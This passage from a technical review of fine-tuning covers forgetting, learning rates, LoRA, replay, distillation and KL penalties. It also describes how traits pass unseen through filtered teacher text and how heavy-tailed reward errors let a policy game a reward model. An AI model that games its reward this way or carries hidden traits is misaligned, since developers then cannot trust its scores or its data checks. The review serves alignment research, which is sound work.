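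Training longer at a low learning rate does not fully substitute for a higher rate. On chemistry, a third epoch at a low rate slightly increased the gain and hardly changed retention, but the model still learned less than it did in two epochs at a higher rate. Joshi and colleagues did not test much longer runs.

### Off-policy data or a high learning rate?

*RL's Razor* and Chen and colleagues attribute much of SFT's forgetting to training on text that the model did not write. To test this explanation, Joshi and colleagues repeated four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, changing only the learning rate and batch size of SFT. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task and the change in the other abilities, in points:

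| | SFT, original rate | SFT, lower rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 9.3 / −33.0 | 12.1 / +0.6 | 12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-following | 22.6 / −25.9 | 18.2 / −1.6 | 21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 4.3 / −24.0 | 6.2 / −2.7 | 8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instruction-following | 26.3 / −20.8 | 24.6 / −3.9 | 21.6 / −0.3 |

Lowering the learning rate removed most of the forgetting, although the data was just as off-policy. The models also learned more on general knowledge. Off-policy data alone therefore does not cause severe forgetting in these settings.

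GRPO still preserved the smaller model's abilities better, even though Joshi and colleagues searched for good SFT settings and ran GRPO with only one configuration per task. All but one of the GRPO runs had a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* had already compared the best trade-offs from many training settings and found that reinforcement learning did better, so the learning rate may not explain the whole difference.

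The evidence fits a more limited claim, that on-policy training makes a poor choice of learning rate less damaging. Chen and colleagues' released SFT script used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the 8-billion-parameter model and 10⁻⁴ for the smaller one. If they used the same rates for Self-SFT, which trains a model on its own correct answers, this could explain some of the heavy forgetting in those runs.

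### What a small fixed rate costs

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already argued for smaller learning rates in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They trained models on medical calculations and on matching shopping queries to products, two tasks that open models do poorly. A rate of 10⁻⁶ generally gave task scores close to those at higher rates, with much less damage to the models' skills in mathematics, coding and instruction-following. They point out that many reports of severe forgetting came from training at rates such as 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

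Their theory bounds the damage for a fixed improvement Δ on the new task, where λ is the size of each update to the model's distribution:

$$\text{damage} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

The constants k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. A smaller step reduces only the second term, so even with tiny steps, the possible damage grows with the amount learned. Lin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In some cases a small learning rate did not eliminate forgetting, and in others it left a noticeable gap on the new task.

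The safe learning rate is also lower when the answers contain more tokens to which the model assigns low probability. When the shopping data contained only labels, without written reasoning, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked about as well as 10⁻⁶. The same paper proposes TALR, a method that gives low-probability tokens less weight in the loss. At 10⁻⁶ on the medical task, TALR raised the average general score from 69.2% to 71.7% but lowered the task score from 53.4% to 50.1%.

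New facts are made of improbable tokens, and there a small rate does much worse. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, trained two models on biographies of invented authors. The table shows accuracy on questions about the authors, followed by the average change on four general tests:

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5% / 0 | 52.8% / 0 |
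| SFT | 83.5% / −9.6 | 83.3% / −9.0 |
| SFT, small fixed rate | 65.8% / −1.5 | 69.5% / −1.4 |
| SFT with a penalty on weight changes | 83.5% / −5.4 | 82.8% / −6.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% / +0.1 | 84.3% / −1.2 |

The small fixed rate lost more than half of the gain on Qwen and nearly half on Llama. This is partly because Prashant and colleagues chose the highest rate that kept average forgetting below 2 points, while they tuned the other methods for accuracy on the new task. Still, no fixed rate they tried combined full learning with little forgetting.

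FINCH, their alternative, changes the learning rate during training. They prove that the forgetting caused by one step of plain gradient descent is at most about

$$C\,\eta\,\sqrt{L}$$

where L is the current training loss and C is a constant. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the target's, and that gap is at most proportional to the square root of the loss. FINCH therefore sets η in proportion to 1/√L, up to a maximum. A loss of 4 gives half the rate of a loss of 1, and a loss of 0.25 gives twice that rate. Training starts cautiously and speeds up as the model comes to fit the data.

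Across two models and three tasks, FINCH reduced total forgetting from 61.9 points to 3.9 while keeping task scores close to those of ordinary SFT. The experiments used AdamW, which the proof does not cover. AdamW rescales gradients, so a high loss does not necessarily produce a large step. Rofin and colleagues' results suggest that the schedule might also work because it keeps steps small in the early phase, when features rotate most.

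Other safeguards did less to reduce forgetting. Explicitly penalizing the squared distance of the weights from their starting values removed only 44% of the forgetting on Qwen and 29% on Llama. Prashant and colleagues tested only one penalty strength, so a better setting may exist. They also tried clipping gradients, which limits the size of the gradient used in each update. On Qwen, lowering the limit from 1 to 0.01 reduced forgetting only from 9.6 to 8.3 points, and stricter limits mainly prevented the model from learning.

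Neither paper identifies a learning rate that is small enough in general to preserve a model's abilities. Lin and colleagues consider 5 × 10⁻⁶ relatively large, but Joshi and colleagues' model kept nearly all its abilities when fine-tuned on chemistry at 3 × 10⁻⁵.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts which changes to the weights are possible. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

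$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072. The adapter responds to only 16 directions in the layer's input, so it leaves the output unchanged for any input with no component in those directions. But the rank doesn't limit how strongly the adapter responds. Even a rank of 1 sets no maximum distance from the starting model, so LoRA is an implicit constraint by the definition used here.

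Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, derived a bound that links rank to KL divergence. It applies to a one-layer classifier with yes-or-no outputs, trained by plain gradient descent for t steps. With high probability, and ignoring terms of order η², the reverse KL from the starting policy is at most Me^M, where

$$M = C\,(2\sqrt{r} + \sqrt{d} + \sqrt{k})^2, \qquad C = \eta\sqrt{k}\,G\,t\,(1 + \eta\sqrt{k}\,G)^t$$

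Here k and d are the sizes of the layer's input and output, and G is an upper bound on the size of the gradient. The proof adds up the largest changes that t steps could make to A and B, then converts the resulting change in the outputs into a KL divergence.

The rank has little influence on this bound. With k and d at 2,048, raising r from 4 to 128 increases M by 43%, while doubling the number of steps more than doubles M. The bound is also extremely loose. At rank 4 and G = 1, with the learning rate and length of the GRPO runs in the same paper, M is about 650, so the bound allows a KL of more than e^650 nats. Rottman and colleagues present it as a source of intuition, not a guarantee for language models.

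Their experiments are more informative. They trained three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with GRPO on school mathematics for 300 steps. KL divergence from the starting model grew with rank and was roughly ten times as large at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below. Averaged over ranks, removing the KL penalty changed each model's accuracy on each test by about 2 points or less, although the change at a single rank was as large as 9 points.

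They also compared rank-16 LoRA with full fine-tuning on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. With and without a KL penalty, LoRA stayed about ten times closer to the starting model than full fine-tuning did. Without the penalty, the reward fell to zero in full fine-tuning but stayed just below 4 with LoRA, about the same as LoRA's reward with the penalty. In this test, LoRA limited drift more than the KL penalty did.

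Rottman and colleagues used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, in every run, but LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. When Lin and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for every method, LoRA scored 18.1% on the medical task and full fine-tuning scored 53.4%. Rottman and colleagues' LoRA models may therefore have stayed close to the starting model partly because the learning rate was too low for LoRA. They also ran each configuration only once.

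Several SFT experiments support LoRA as a safeguard:

- *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on BERT, a small model that classifies text, trained on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 0.6 points with LoRA and 19.9 with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning still had the higher final accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%.
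- *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review, cites evidence that instruction tuning with LoRA shifts token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does. It also cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate.
- Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, taught a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to label parts of speech from 64 examples. Full fine-tuning reduced its accuracy on general-knowledge questions to zero, while LoRA left it stable.

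The protection against forgetting weakened with more training. In Bohnet and colleagues' LoRA runs, accuracy on the general-knowledge questions fell below 20% with 512 training examples. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a LoRA model kept improving at mathematics until about the twelfth epoch, but by then it had lost about 5.5 points on tests of its earlier abilities.

Bohnet and colleagues also report that lowering the learning rate did not let full fine-tuning learn the task without severe forgetting. At 5 × 10⁻⁴ the model still forgot a great deal, and at 10⁻⁴ it avoided severe forgetting but failed to learn the task. Their lowest rate was the highest that Joshi and colleagues tried, so the two results do not conflict.

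In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) give the strongest evidence against relying on LoRA to limit forgetting. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B at many learning rates and measured learning and forgetting at several points in each run. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. In the GPT-2 experiments, higher ranks generally gave a better trade-off than lower ones, whereas lower ranks should do better if low rank itself protected old abilities.

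Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 models with either AdamW or Muon, a newer optimiser. For a given amount of learning, each model forgot least when they fine-tuned it with the optimiser they had used to pretrain it.

A 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues obtained the same result when they compared the methods only at the learning rate that was best for the new task. Full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate also learns less and forgets less, and in their experiments it gave a better tradeoff between the two than LoRA did. LoRA can therefore reduce forgetting when a developer tunes the learning rate only for the new task, as Prashant and colleagues also found. Their models lost 7.4 and 5.3 points on the general tests with LoRA, compared with 9.6 and 9.0 with ordinary SFT.

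## Replayed data and distillation teachers

Training data can help keep a model close to its starting model during supervised fine-tuning, where the loss has no term that does this. In replay, the trainer mixes examples of the new task with text that shows the old behaviour. This text can come from stored examples of earlier tasks, or the model can write it before training begins.

### Replay as a KL penalty

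Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, add a replay loss with weight λ to the loss on the new task:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

If a frozen copy of the starting model writes the replay text, the ordinary next-token loss on that text averages to the forward KL plus a constant, just like the likelihood term that some DPO variants apply to reference samples:

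$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[-\ln \pi(y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) + H(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here H is the entropy, the average of −ln π_ref(y), and training cannot change it. In the three-answer example, H is 0.943. The replay loss is 1.315 for the model that promotes C and 2.131 for the model that drops B, and subtracting H gives their forward KLs of 0.37 and 1.19. A training run that looks like plain SFT can therefore include an explicit constraint through its choice of data.

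If the new data answer C to the same prompt every time, the total loss is lowest at a weighted mixture of the new data and the reference model:

| Replay weight λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

Every answer keeps at least λ/(1 + λ) of its original probability, however many times the trainer repeats the new data. If B is a refusal, the model at λ = 1 still refuses half as often as before. The reverse KL penalty in RLHF sets no such minimum. The replay minimum applies only to prompts that the replay text covers, where it also limits how much the model can learn. When the old and new prompts differ, a model with enough capacity can minimize both losses.

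Marek and colleagues first tested replay on a model with 2 million parameters, which learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell sharply without replay, but did not fall when the training data included samples from a copy of the model frozen before each new task.

### Replay text from another source

A more realistic test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose pretraining data is not public. Marek and colleagues prompted it with only the marker that opens a document. Although the model was instruction-tuned, it produced text like its pretraining data, including a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. They also tried the pretraining text of OLMo 3, an open model, as a substitute for the unpublished data.

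They then fine-tuned the Llama model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. A forward KL penalty almost completely prevented forgetting and worked equally well on the model's own text and the OLMo text. Results with the next-token loss depended heavily on which text was replayed, and using this loss on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay at all.

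The KL penalty compares the model's predictions with the starting model's at every position in the text, so it is zero at the start of training, whoever wrote the text. The next-token loss is lowest when the model reproduces the text. Suppose the starting model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a substitute source always answers C. The next-token loss would push the model towards C, while a KL penalty on the same prompt would keep it near the starting probabilities. OLMo's data probably acted as a second new task.

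Even on samples from the starting model, where the KL penalty and the next-token loss have the same average gradient, the KL penalty's gradient is less noisy. It uses the starting model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, whereas the next-token loss uses only the sampled token.

None of the three tests measured refusals. Text that opens like a web page or a program contains few requests that a model should refuse, so this replay constrains the model's answers to harmful requests only through the shared weights. A developer who wants to preserve refusals would need replay prompts that elicit them.

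### What replay cannot make room for

A constraint on old behaviour can conflict with new learning if the model has no spare capacity, since language models store only roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models and then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a KL penalty on English text. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. But a model with 6 million parameters, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

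For small or heavily trained models, the strength of the penalty only determined whether Spanish or English suffered. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish, but these models forgot a great deal of English. With a strong penalty, they had not reached the target after 100 passes over the data. This conflict may be common in practice, because developers train small commercial models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. But the evidence comes from models of at most a few hundred million parameters.

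Replay also reduces the forgetting that a high learning rate causes. A low rate protects old abilities but needs proportionally more steps. When Marek and colleagues mixed Spanish and replayed English in the same batches, training at a high rate reached the Spanish target much sooner, with little forgetting. A lower rate still reduced forgetting further.

### Choosing examples by predicted drift

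Besides adding replay text, a trainer can protect the old behaviour by leaving out new examples that would damage it. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) selects a subset of a large training pool using a small set of examples of the target skill and a set of reference prompts on which the model should stay the same.

Their method starts from an approximation to the forward KL on the reference prompts after a small change Δ in the weights:

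$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\,\Delta$$

The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly a weight change in each direction alters the model's answers to those prompts. The method finds the update that most improves the target skill while keeping this predicted drift within a limit ρ. It then picks training examples whose gradients roughly add up to that update, and the developer runs ordinary SFT on them.

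In one of the paper's synthetic examples, the model has two weights that benefit the target skill equally, but moving the first causes 25 times as much drift as moving the second. A step of length 1 that moves both equally has a predicted drift of 6.5. A step of the same length that moves almost only the second weight can keep 76% of the gain with a predicted drift of 0.57. When the skill depends mainly on the first weight, much less of the drift can be avoided while keeping most of the gain.

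Jung and colleagues report that SAFE-DRIFT beats rehearsal, another name for replay. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B on programming, with sentences from StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes, as the reference. The rehearsal runs combined replay with three other ways of selecting data. Their results look different beside the runs that used the same selection methods without replay. Each cell gives the gain in the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt, in points, and the KL on held-out reference text:

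| Selection method | No replay | 10% replay | 20% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIR | 14.8 / 0.011 | 5.2 / 0.019 | 4.3 / 0.022 |
| LESS | 11.7 / 0.010 | 2.2 / 0.015 | 2.4 / 0.018 |
| Prismatic | 13.5 / 0.013 | 1.9 / 0.020 | 1.3 / 0.023 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | 12.5 / 0.013 | – | – |

Replay increased the drift it was supposed to prevent, and most of the programming gain disappeared. The replayed sentences came from StereoSet, half stereotyped and half anti-stereotyped, and the Verilog experiment suggests this happened because the next-token loss taught the model to write them. The comparison is therefore evidence against replaying text the model didn't write, but it doesn't show how SAFE-DRIFT would compare with replaying the model's own samples. Without replay, two of the three other selection methods produced slightly less drift than SAFE-DRIFT.

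A KL penalty was a stronger competitor. In a second experiment, on medical questions, the reference prompts tested social bias and truthfulness:

| | Gain on medical questions | Change in reference score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-DRIFT | 3.4 | −3.5 | 4.00 |
| LESS with a KL penalty | 2.1 | +0.7 | 1.97 |
| Prismatic with a KL penalty | 3.0 | +0.9 | 1.53 |

The penalised runs drifted less than half as far and lost between 0.4 and 1.3 points of the medical gain. In this setting, predicted and measured KL had a rank correlation of 0.97 across SAFE-DRIFT's own runs. But the budget applies to one small hypothetical step from the starting weights. Jung and colleagues state that it guarantees nothing about the model after a full run, in which no term pulls the weights back.

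### What a distillation loss measures

Distillation replaces the training text or the reward with a teacher. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, write the on-policy loss for a prompt x as

$$\sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}),\; \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The student π generates the answer y. At each token, D measures the divergence between the student's probabilities and those of the teacher π_T, which may also receive extra information c. The objective does not include the starting model. A student that matches its teacher perfectly ends up as far from its starting point as the teacher is, so that distance depends on the choice of teacher.

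If the teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model with no extra information, the distillation loss is purely a constraint, because it can only pull the student back toward the starting model. Thinking Machines proposed using this to repair a model after SFT, by distilling from the original model on general prompts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, and the model recovered only part of what it had lost.

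Offline distillation has the same target, but the teacher's text seldom shows the student how to handle situations that arise from its own mistakes. Shenfeld and colleagues compared offline and on-policy distillation on a tool-use task, using the same teacher. They tested two offline versions, SFT on the teacher's text and matching the teacher's probabilities on that text. Both did better than SFT on the original demonstrations but worse than on-policy distillation. The test measured task success, so it does not show which method forgets less.

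### A teacher that moves with the student

Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) uses one model as both student and teacher. The student is given only the question, while the teacher is also given an expert's answer and an instruction to respond in its own words. The student generates an answer, and training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's at each token.

Before training, this teacher is both capable and close to the student. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them when shown a demonstration. The teacher's reverse KL from the starting model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT on the demonstrations. The 0.68 figure was measured before any training, and the student could end up farther from the starting model than that.

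It could be larger because the teacher moves. After each update, the trainer sets the teacher's weights φ to a running average that includes the student's weights θ:

$$\varphi \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\varphi + \alpha\,\theta$$

At α = 1%, the starting weights make up 37% of the teacher after 100 updates and 0.7% after 500. The rest is a blend of later versions of the student, so the teacher can gradually move away from its starting weights over a long run.

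In the three-answer example, suppose that seeing a demonstration multiplies the odds of C by four. With a frozen teacher, the student's probability of C rises from 0.10 to 0.31 and stops. If the trainer then copies the student into the teacher and repeats the process, the probability reaches 0.64, and after a third round 0.88. The same arithmetic applies to resetting the reference model in RLHF. A real demonstration should matter less once the student has absorbed it, and training settles when seeing the demonstration no longer changes the model's answers. But that condition does not involve the starting model, so policies at very different distances from the starting model can satisfy it.

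Shenfeld and colleagues derive SDFT from a reward with a KL penalty, but the penalty measures distance from the current policy rather than the starting model. Only implicit constraints keep the student near its starting model: the slow averaging of the teacher's weights, training on the student's own samples, the learning rate, and the modest effect of a demonstration on the teacher's output.

Freezing the teacher would keep the target constant, but in the paper's tests it consistently gave lower scores because a frozen teacher did not include what the student had learned. Using the current student as the teacher made training unstable because small random changes fed back into the target. Using the running average as the teacher avoided both problems.

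A model trained with SDFT learned three skills in sequence and kept them, while one trained with SFT lost each skill as it learned the next. On questions about natural disasters after the model's training data ended, the SDFT model answered 89% fully correctly and the SFT model 80%. SDFT depends on how well the model learns from examples in its prompt. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with SFT, whereas a 14-billion-parameter model did 7 points better. SDFT also took about four times as long to train as SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the new task, and the previous section showed that tuning SFT for retention closes much of the gap.

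The student can also learn behavior that makes sense only for the teacher. Some students began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although they had not been given a text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss removed most of these phrases.

### When self-distillation forgets more

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less favourable verdict on self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a close relative of SDFT in which the teacher sees feedback or a correct solution. It compares SDPO with GRPO, whereas SDFT's designers compared their method with SFT.

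In one experiment, models trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. SDPO with a frozen teacher learned faster at first, reaching 56.4% on competition mathematics after the first stage, against 44.7% for GRPO. By the end, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and it scored 9.9% on tool use, far below the model before training. When the teacher was updated toward the student at α = 5%, the model's scores collapsed after the third stage and stayed near zero. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

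The speed of the teacher's updates mattered even within a single task. After training on mathematics alone, the fast-moving teacher left the competition score at 34.4%, barely above the original 32.7%. When Wang and colleagues updated the teacher by the same overall amount but in one jump every ten steps, the score reached 55.0%. The changing teacher therefore did less harm when it stayed fixed long enough for the student to learn from it, probably because random fluctuations no longer entered the teacher at every step.

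They also prove that SDPO lacks the bias towards nearby solutions that *RL's Razor* attributes to reinforcement learning. The policy that follows the teacher exactly is further from the starting model in reverse KL than the closest policy that succeeds equally often. The difference equals the KL divergence of the teacher-following policy from that closest policy.

In the three-answer example with B and C both correct, the closest policy to the starting model with 99% accuracy gives B a probability of 0.79 and C 0.20, and is 0.64 nats from the starting model. A teacher that has seen C as the model answer might give B 0.29 and C 0.70, which is just as accurate but 1.23 nats away. The additional 0.59 nats come from copying the demonstration's choice between two correct answers. On-policy sampling changes which text the student trains on, but the training targets for that text still come from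 the teacher.

The theorem concerns the target, not the trained student, and inferring more forgetting from a larger KL relies on the disputed link discussed earlier. Direct measurements are still consistent with this reasoning, since SDPO changed both the weights and the content of answers more than GRPO did. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones repaired some of the damage. SDPO had lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 62.9% to 58.7%, and an equal average of the two sets of weights brought it back to 62.3%.

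### What the teacher sees

Freezing the teacher does not guarantee that the student stays close to the starting model, because the extra information given to the teacher also shapes the target. In *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Davion and Rui (2026) kept the teacher at the starting weights and varied only what it saw: a worked solution, feedback on an earlier attempt, or a rephrased question. In some runs a larger model wrote this material. In others the model wrote it for itself, with or without a program to check the answers. Using these combinations on three datasets produced 27 versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

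The trained models' reverse KL from the starting model ranged from 0.02 to 4.10 nats per token. Changing the kind of information typically changed the KL by a factor of 7.2, while changing its author changed it by a factor of only 1.4. Part of this variation reflects the length of the answers. Worked solutions to logic puzzles produced the highest KL per token, but the trained models' answers were only about five tokens long, so the total was 20.6 nats. One mathematics run had a KL of only 0.09 nats per token, but its total over a typical answer was 40.4 nats.

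The change in KL did not predict forgetting well, whether measured per token or per answer. Its rank correlation with average accuracy on five older tests was −0.19 per token and −0.48 per answer. That average fell by at most 3 points in any run, but some individual tests fell further, with a loss of up to 8.3 points on instruction-following. Davion and Rui trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

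Models that reason at length before answering have more to lose. Kaur and colleagues trained the reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with different teachers and tested it on three sets of competition problems:

| Teacher | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, shown the solution | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, shown the solution | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped the student, but not when the teacher was shown the solution. A teacher that has the solution has little need to reconsider its approach, so it gives low probability to the words reasoning models use when they do, such as "wait" and "maybe". The student learned to use these words less and wrote shorter answers, even though it had no solution to work from. Kaur and colleagues trained five reasoning models using each model as its own teacher, and all five lost accuracy, by between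 0.8 and 6.4 points.

With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as before or better, but they did worse with a limit of 32,000 or more. Testing them only on short answers would therefore have missed the loss. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution.

### Traits hidden in teacher text

A student can also inherit traits that aren't visible in the teacher's text. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, a system prompt tells the teacher to love a certain animal, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers remove any text that mentions the animal and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student then names that animal more often than it did before fine-tuning when asked for its favourite. The effect is reliable only when teacher and student start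 from the same model.

This means a developer can't control the drift by checking the data, because the text passes any filter for the trait and the loss on it looks normal.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty can block the transfer. Their method, liminal training, adds a forward KL penalty to SFT, measured on the teacher's answers. The penalty has full weight during the first of three epochs and then declines steadily to zero. They trained five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on number lists or on solutions to school mathematics problems. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the probability of naming the animal and in mathematics accuracy:

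| | Animal, after number lists | Animal, after mathematics | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral teacher, plain SFT | 0.0 | −0.2 | +25.2 |
| Biased teacher, plain SFT | +3.0 | +3.3 | +23.0 |
| Biased teacher, decaying KL penalty | +0.2 | +0.9 | +22.2 |

On average, the penalty removed most of the transfer and reduced accuracy only slightly, but its effects varied widely between models. Gemma-3-4B accounted for most of the transfer in the mathematics setting, and the penalty cut its rise from 13.3 points to 4.1. Llama-3-8B had picked up very little of the trait, but the penalty still reduced its gain in mathematics by 7.3 points.

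The penalty measured only how the model continued number lists or solved problems, yet it changed what the model said about animals. An explicit constraint on the training prompts protected behaviour elsewhere through the shared weights. As Yanagisawa and colleagues weakened a constant penalty, mathematics accuracy rose first and then levelled off. Weakening the penalty beyond that point mostly increased the trait.

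Applying the penalty only in the first epoch worked about as well as decaying it, and both gave a better balance than any constant penalty. Penalties that came only in the last epoch, or that grew during training, did worse than a constant one. The model had already begun to acquire the trait by the time these penalties took effect, and they also held back useful learning. This fits the finding in the previous section that large learning rates do most of their damage in the first steps. Two alternatives, rewording the prompts and freezing the model's early layers, were less consistent.

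The traits were mild: a favourite animal and, in a further experiment, a habit of answering in French. Yanagisawa and colleagues also averaged the scores over the whole of training, because the traits often surged and then faded. A trait that emerged in the last steps, when the penalty was almost zero, would barely change that average.

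## What closeness can guarantee about safety

Developers often defend explicit constraints on safety grounds. A penalty, they argue, gives a guarantee, while a small learning rate or a short run gives only a hope. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The penalty bounds the model's distance from the reference model.
2. It does so on the prompts where safety is at stake.
3. A small distance means a small change in behaviour.
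4. Implicit constraints offer none of this.

### A price that a large reward can outbid

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the penalty does bound the distance. At the penalised optimum, no answer can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model, because the normalising sum Z is at least 1. The table takes R = 1 and a harmful answer that starts at 0.01% and is the only one to earn the reward:

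| β | Largest possible factor | Harmful answer at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 99.998% |
| 0.0001 | about 10^4343 | Practically 100% |

The bound is useful at 0.5 and nearly worthless at 0.1, and many recipes use smaller values still.

These figures describe the exact optimum, which a real training run may never reach. The limit of R/β nats on the average reverse KL also applies to any other policy that scores at least as high as the reference model on the penalised objective, which a developer can check after training. However, this limit does not restrict how much more likely any single answer can become.

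Neither bound applies if the reward has no maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward models with heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. It proves that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

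The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The table shows how far this moves the model from the reference model when c = 10, under two reward distributions. The reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the first, which is heavy-tailed, and e^(−t) in the second, which is not.

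| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t afterwards | KL, tail 1/t³ | KL, tail e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can achieve the same gain in reward while staying almost as close as we like to the reference model. The formula for the penalised optimum also stops applying, because Z is infinite at every β. Nearly all of the policy's answers are ones the reference model would have given, so the model is no more useful than before, although its measured reward is very high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

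The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the starting model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They also prove that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, quality rises without limit as β falls to zero. The errors probably aren't independent in practice, since Gao and colleagues saw quality fall when optimizing against ordinary reward models.

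A developer can restore the bound by capping the reward, as a pass-or-fail checker does automatically. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping distorts tasks whose true rewards are heavy-tailed, such as trading. The other remedy is to change the penalty. The Rényi divergence of order α is

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_y \pi(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}$$

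The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the reverse KL as α falls to 1, and higher orders penalize large probability ratios more. At infinite order, it equals the logarithm of the largest ratio. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that limiting the divergence at any order above 1 also limits the gain in reward, for a class of heavy tails that excludes power laws such as 1/t³.

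One experiment compared KL and Rényi penalties in GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the reward made heavy-tailed by raising its magnitude to a power of 6, 8 or 10. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and mostly levelled off. The results were similar when a policy searched for nonsense token sequences that fool a reward model. But every run used a penalty coefficient of β = 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty. The optimal policy under a Rényi penalty also gives zero probability to answers that score below a certain threshold, so it could stop refusing entirely if the reward model scores refusals low.

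### Distance on the right prompts

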